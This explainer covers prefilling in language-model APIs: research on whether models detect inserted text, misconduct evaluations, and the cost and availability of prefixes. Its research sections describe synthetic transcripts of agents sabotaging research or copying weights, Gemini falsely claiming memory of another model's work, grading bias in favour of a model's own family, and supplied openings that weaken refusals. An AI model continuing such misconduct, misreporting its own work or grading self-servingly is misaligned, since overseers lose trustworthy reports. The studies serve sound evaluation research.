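*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to their own text. The researchers measured entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as its probabilities spread out. Five chat models each processed replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The researchers traced part of this effect to an internal signal for surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was. This is expected, since a model tends to give high probability to text it has sampled.

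Their other experiments complicate the last step of the argument. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open version and a specific one, such as "Think of a food" and a prompt about haggis. With an open prompt, Llama 3.1 70B usually chose the same topic each time, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first token. The researchers then supplied an opening on a different topic, such as "Haggis is". These openings came from the model's own replies to the specific prompts, so their style was not foreign to it, but they still raised the entropy of the text that followed.

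Next, the researchers told the model to answer a prompt and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the cached vectors for the user's message and no others. They did this in two situations:

- The model answered the open prompt freely, and the researchers swapped in the vectors from the specific prompt. In all eight domains, the model then wrongly reported a supplied opening for at least one timing of the swap.
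- The researchers supplied "Haggis is" after the open prompt, then swapped in the vectors from the haggis prompt. In the five domains where short openings reliably triggered detection, the probability of reporting an insertion had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

The swap could change the verdict even after the answer was complete. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a plan stored at the user's message. It wasn't using the surprise signal to do this. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change, but the rest of the swap had the full effect.

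These results don't refute the first two steps, because in ordinary use the tokens determine the stored vectors, and the researchers had to overwrite those vectors by hand. But the last step needs a broader meaning of "unlikely". A supplied opening can match the model's style and still be recognizable as supplied because it doesn't fit what the model was about to write in reply to that prompt. The false alarms also show that the verdict is an inference, since the model denied writing text that it had generated. The evidence comes from one older model and a handful of simple prompts.

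### Detection and resistance

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on harmless preferences, with questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?" A model that rejects a supplied passage about taking over the world may be reacting to the content rather than the insertion, and harmless questions largely avoid this problem. They collected 1,527 questions, asked each in seven phrasings, and kept for each model those it answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

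They then inserted text in favor of the option the model normally rejects. They did this in three ways:

- They supplied the beginning of its reasoning and cut it off in the middle of a sentence.
- They supplied roughly the first 25 words of its answer, also cut off in the middle of a sentence.
- They added a complete earlier answer to the conversation, followed by a user message asking for one final choice.

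The two measured outcomes are detection and resistance. Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, answers that it did not write some of the text. Resistance means its final answer moves away from the inserted position, whether or not it notices the insertion. Detection scores use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inserted and untouched text, so a model that always claims the text as its own scores 50%.

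On inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted 48.6% of the time. Because it never disowned untouched text, that accuracy means it flagged about 35% of the insertions. It flagged a similar share of inserted openings but only 9% of inserted earlier answers. Four of the eight models in the benchmark, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing.

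Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Inserted text | Flagged it but kept its position | Resisted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

An inserted opening commits the current sentence to a position, and the model often continued in that direction even when it later disowned the words. When the inserted text was an earlier answer, the model was starting a new turn and could give its usual preference.

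These detection rates are low estimates because the model had to answer immediately. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning. Detection improved when the model could reason first or was told how such insertions work. It got worse when the model was asked only whether it had written every word. Warning the model in advance raised both detection and resistance, but the model also abandoned 12% of untouched earlier answers, up from 1%.

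### Style, success and formatting

The researchers also had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its arguments. This made the odds of Claude Opus 4.5 detecting the text 4.7 times as high, but had little effect on resistance. Whether the text argued against the model's preference had a small effect on detection and a very large one on resistance. Rewording mattered less for some other models, and made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash.

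Imitation, by contrast, reduced detection. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text at the researchers' request. When they also gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier answers. This is good evidence for the same-tokens argument, which implies that detection will disappear as the supplied text approaches what the model would have written anyway.

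Some cues that text was inserted are unrelated to the model's style. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible tag around the reasoning. The researchers used that tag because they could not write into the model's real reasoning. These explanations suggest that the test's format made detection easier, though they may not give the true cause.

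In transcripts of coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully fixing a bug and replied, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini hadn't done the work, and the same-tokens argument rules out any such memory even if it had.

The testing software had also added hidden tags to some messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The tags did not appear in the software's transcript viewer, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of insertion. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on one set of chat transcripts. On coding tasks, they shifted about 8 points in the other direction, which could be chance because there were only 47 transcripts.

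With cues like these, a model's score in one setting is a poor predictor of its score in another. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on coding transcripts and was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

### Models rarely raise the matter

A model that can detect inserted text when asked usually doesn't mention it otherwise. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and had 14 models continue them. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation, the inserted turn was about unrelated software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told only to continue, it carried on as if the turn weren't there.

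The original turns came from existing datasets, so this test measures whether a model detects a mismatch within a conversation, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

Asking a model directly doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) supplied the openings of replies by ten open models, then asked each model whether it had meant to say that. Among replies where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% on average. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not the opening was supplied.

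### What a continued transcript shows

Safety researchers often supply a transcript in which an AI agent has already begun to misbehave, and test whether the model continues. This lets them study situations that the model would rarely or never reach on its own. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of agents engaged in misconduct such as sabotaging research or copying model weights without permission. They cut off each transcript shortly before another harmful step and had the model take over. GPT-5.2 did not continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

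Such a test measures the second of two factors. If h is the history of misconduct, the probability that a model both starts and continues it is

P(h | x) × P(continues | x, h)

Suppose a model continues the misconduct in 10% of the supplied transcripts but would begin such misconduct itself in only one of 10,000 tasks. If it also continued 10% of the misconduct it began, it would both begin and continue misconduct in one of 100,000 tasks. A model that never begins misconduct could still score 10% on the test. That score would matter if an attacker could insert such transcripts into the model's context, but it wouldn't show that the model tends to misbehave unprompted.

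Under the same-tokens argument, the rate for a particular transcript is the same no matter who wrote it. But the 10% may not carry over to misconduct that a model writes itself, because that misconduct may look quite different from the misconduct in another model's transcripts, and the model may react to it differently. G. and Lindsey similarly point out that a model's behavior after a supplied opening isn't the same as its natural behavior.

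A good score can therefore overstate a model's willingness to break off its own misconduct. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the earlier messages in 88% of the misconduct transcripts, and it might be less willing to break off misconduct that looked like its own. The 88% is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable misconduct by Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so they couldn't measure how often it wrongly denied writing its own messages. Such errors can be common, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding work in another test.

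A model can also reject bad content without detecting that it was inserted. Wang and colleagues repeated the preference test with questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. On inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. It tended to treat the inserted position as its own mistake or to object to the question. A high score on a misconduct test therefore doesn't require detection. The researchers list other possible reasons for better scores, including a stronger tendency to return to good behavior and a better ability to recognize that the model is being tested.

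One remedy is to use the model's own transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can tell tests from real use, collects new test transcripts from every model it evaluates instead of reusing another model's. This avoids text in another model's style, but evaluators still need to insert text to show misconduct that the model doesn't produce. They can make the insertion less conspicuous by imitating the model's ordinary replies and checking the raw requests for stray formatting. They can also measure separately whether the model notices the inserted text, using its own untouched transcripts as a control where these exist.

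### Later models

The newest models in these detection studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current. Anthropic has since published a related measure for later models, full-turn prefill susceptibility. An investigator model inserts complete harmful turns written as if the tested model had produced them, and a judge scores how badly the tested model behaves afterwards. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5, but less so than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic had earlier reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, so newer models aren't always more resistant.

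This measures something closer to resistance than to detection, and it doesn't show whether the models recognized the inserted turns. Some of the tests of Mythos 5.1 also inserted text into its reasoning, which commercial users can't do.

Telling a model who wrote a text can change how it judges that text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluators who use a model as a judge can avoid this bias by not telling it who wrote the text.

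## Where each method is available and what it costs

Every chat model accepts instructions, but a prefix works only where the provider lets a developer leave the assistant's turn unfinished. Anthropic used to recommend prefixes but no longer supports them in its newer models. Developers who run open models on their own servers can still use them.

### Who can still supply a prefix

In 2025, Anthropic documented prefilling as an ordinary feature with two restrictions. It did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it replies. A prefill also could not end with a space, a restriction that prevents one common token-boundary problem.

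For Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 on, the API rejects a request that ends with an unfinished assistant message and returns a 400 error (invalid request). Developers can still place assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says this is because the models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling no longer need it. Providers also have a safety reason to restrict supplied openings, which can weaken a model's trained refusals, but Anthropic doesn't give that reason there.

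The conflict with reasoning can't fully explain why prefills were withdrawn. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even with reasoning off, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts one in that case. Some recent Claude models always have reasoning on, so the old restriction would have ruled out prefills for them anyway.

Few Claude models that accept a prefix are still available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the company's API on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on January 22, 2027. Haiku 4.5 will then be the only Claude model on the API that accepts a prefix. Anthropic has not announced a retirement date for it and gives at least 60 days' notice, so it should remain available until at least February 2027. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate.

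Bamberger and colleagues list GPT, Claude and Gemini as commercial services that don't offer prefilling, but older Claude models still offer it while they remain available. The evidence on Gemini is thin. In a post on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user describes a file-creation feature that worked on Gemini but failed on Claude, apparently because it relied on a prefill. This doesn't establish that Gemini supports prefilling, because the software may have handled Gemini differently, and a service can accept a prefill without continuing the unfinished message.

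LiteLLM lists DeepSeek and Mistral as services that accept an assistant message marked as a prefix. The list also includes Anthropic, with no exception for newer models, and its sample reply from DeepSeek dates from August 2024, so a developer should check whether the specific model supports prefixes. LiteLLM has a function for this check.

Open models give the most freedom. STATe uses vLLM's continue_final_message setting for prefills. In May 2026, llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, gained the same setting (llama.cpp change record, *server, webui*). It could already continue a prefill, so the change mainly helps software written for vLLM. The "Continue" button in llama.cpp's web interface now uses the setting too.

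### Rewriting a prefix as an instruction

Anthropic recommends a different replacement for each common use of a prefill:

| Former use | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the output format | A request for the format, or structured outputs |
| Choosing a label in a classification task | Structured outputs, or a tool with a field that allows only the valid labels |
| Skipping an introduction | A system prompt that asks for a direct answer |
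| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue |
| Repeating a reminder in a long conversation | The same reminder in the user's turn |

None of these is meant for a developer who needs the reply to open with particular words, as in STATe. The nearest substitute is an instruction such as "Begin your reply with 'For example'". *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by a developer writing as ProAndMax, presents a tool that automatically intercepts the unfinished assistant message and turns it into a system prompt instruction to start with that text.

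The converted request no longer fails, but it no longer guarantees the opening. If a model followed the instruction 98% of the time and failures were independent, all ten openings in a ten-step text would be right about 82% of the time. A program can check the first words and retry when they are wrong, which would take an average of 1.02 attempts per step. It would need many more attempts with an opening that the model rarely produces.

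Even the replies that pass the check are not the ones a prefix would have given. If x is the original context, x′ is the context with the instruction added, and f is the opening, then

- a prefix draws the continuation from p(z | x, f)
- an instruction with retries draws it from p(z | x′, f)

The instruction stays in the context for the whole reply, so a model told to begin with "For example" might interpret this as a request for several examples, or use the phrase again in the second paragraph. An experiment on which openings persuade readers would then measure the effect of the instruction along with the effect of the opening itself.

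Using an instruction can also be an advantage on a reasoning model. The instruction is in the context while the model reasons, so the model can look for a case study that suits the opening. A prefix supplied after the reasoning can't affect that search.

Resuming an interrupted reply is harder without a prefill. With one, the model continues exactly where the text broke off, so a program can join the two pieces. If a user message quotes the earlier text instead, the model starts a new reply, and it may repeat a few words, add an introduction or finish the broken sentence differently. Anthropic suggests sending the original request again if the delay doesn't matter to the user.

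Guidance should lose less effectiveness than a prefix when moved into the prompt, because it doesn't dictate exact words. In the tests of first-person reminders, the same request worked about as well in the prompt as in the model's reasoning. But STATe's prompt tells the model to write its internal reasoning in a marked thinking section of the reply. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 might decline such requests and advises developers to remove them. A version of STATe for that model would need to drop the thinking section and put each note in a message before the claim.

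The version of Anthropic's API released on October 21, 2026 also removed temperature, top-p and top-k, settings that developers could use to influence Claude's wording. Anthropic recommends prompting instead. A developer who wants varied openings from the newest Claude models therefore has to ask for them in the prompt.

### What structured outputs restore

Structured outputs make a reply follow a schema, a formal description of its fields and the type of value each can hold. Services usually enforce the schema through constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid reply. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

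p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), for t in V, with the sum over all s in V

A schema for a JSON object requires the output to start with an opening brace, so it can replace the old brace prefix. It also constrains the output through the closing brace, so the model can't add remarks after the data, as it could with a prefix.

A schema controls the form of the output but usually not its wording. It can require a text field called "claim", but the model can begin that field with any words. A developer could add a field before it whose only permitted value is "For example". Those words would then appear in the output, but the claim is a separate string, so the model doesn't have to continue the phrase. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, has a pattern rule that can require a string to start with certain words. Where a service enforces this rule, it works much like a prefix within that field,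 though the whole reply still opens with a brace.

Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, do not let a developer force a tool call. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends naming the tool in an instruction and turning on strict mode. Strict mode ensures that a call fits the schema, but only the instruction leads the model to make the call.

### Why the position of the text affects the cost

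A prefix and a short instruction cost almost the same if both go at the end of the context. With an instruction, the model has to generate the opening itself, and output tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 cost five times as much as input tokens, but the difference is tiny for a two-word opening. Changing text near the start of the context costs much more than adding text at the end.

Prefix caching works only if the beginning of the context is unchanged, so a new first line in the system prompt makes the server process the whole context again.

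Suppose a context has L = 5,000 tokens at the first step, each step adds s = 200, and there are n = 10 steps. The number of tokens that the server has to process from scratch is

- nL + sn(n − 1)/2 = 59,000 if the first line changes at every step
- L + (n − 1)s = 6,800 if the program only adds text at the end

The table gives the cost at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5. A million tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 as input that the server also saves to the cache, $0.20 as input read from the cache, and $20 as output. For simplicity, the table counts all 200 tokens of each step as output and leaves out the model's reasoning.

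| | First line changes at every step | Text added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed from scratch | 59,000 | 6,800 |
| Tokens read from the cache | 0 | 52,200 |
| Input cost | 23.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Output cost | 4.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Total | 27.6 cents | 8.4 cents |

Adding text at the end cuts the input cost by 81% and the total cost by 69%. The percentage saved on the total would be smaller with a long block of reasoning at every step, because the reasoning costs the same either way.

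The server has less text to reprocess when the edit comes later in the prompt. If the changing line comes after the first 4,000 tokens, the server can reuse those tokens at nine of the ten steps, so it processes 23,000 tokens from scratch instead of 59,000. A developer who has to edit the system prompt is therefore better off putting the changing line at the end. On recent Claude models, the developer can instead add a system message mid-conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

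Caching doesn't save money on a single request, because saving tokens to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. In this example it saves money by the second step, when the total input cost is 2.7 cents with caching and 4.1 cents without. The $5 price covers storage for five minutes. If a program waits longer between steps, perhaps for a person to review each claim, an hour of storage is available for $8. That would raise the ten-step input cost to 6.5 cents.

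Recent price changes favor adding text over editing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company halved the price of cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026, to a twentieth of the ordinary input price. On Claude Fable 5.1, cache reads cost a fortieth of the input price. But giving up prefixes can raise the token count. Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5, so the 5,000-token context would grow to about 6,500 tokens.

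### What STATe's search costs

Tree search reuses even more stored computation than a single line of steps, because all branches from the same partial text share everything before their own steering text. Suppose eight branches share a 5,000-token context and each adds 30 tokens of guidance and prefix. The server has to process only 5,240 of their 40,240 total input tokens from scratch, so the other 87% can come from the cache. The reported share for STATe is 93.4%.

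The actions add few tokens. Bamberger and colleagues report that STATe uses about 11,600 tokens per example, compared with about 11,400 for tree search without actions, a difference of about 2%. But STATe takes 4.2 times as long, at 13.48 seconds compared with 3.20, mainly because of the controller.

The reranker controller has to score every action for every partial text. If b partial texts remain at a step and there are m actions, it computes b × m scores for that step. In the argument experiment, which tried every action anyway, it computed as many as 35,100 scores per tree.

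STATe also needs more hardware. Bamberger and colleagues ran the generator on one GPU and the reranker on another, while the baselines needed only one GPU. If both GPUs are reserved for the whole run, STATe uses about 27 GPU-seconds per example, more than eight times as many as ordinary tree search.

The program keeps the wait manageable by sending all the partial texts at a given depth to vLLM together. A three-step argument therefore needs at most three batches for the controller and four each for the generator and the evaluator. A wider search increases the size of the batches but not their number.

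Choosing the actions therefore takes most of the extra time, and supplying the words takes very little. A program that follows a fixed sequence of actions, or picks them at random, doesn't need a reranker to choose them.
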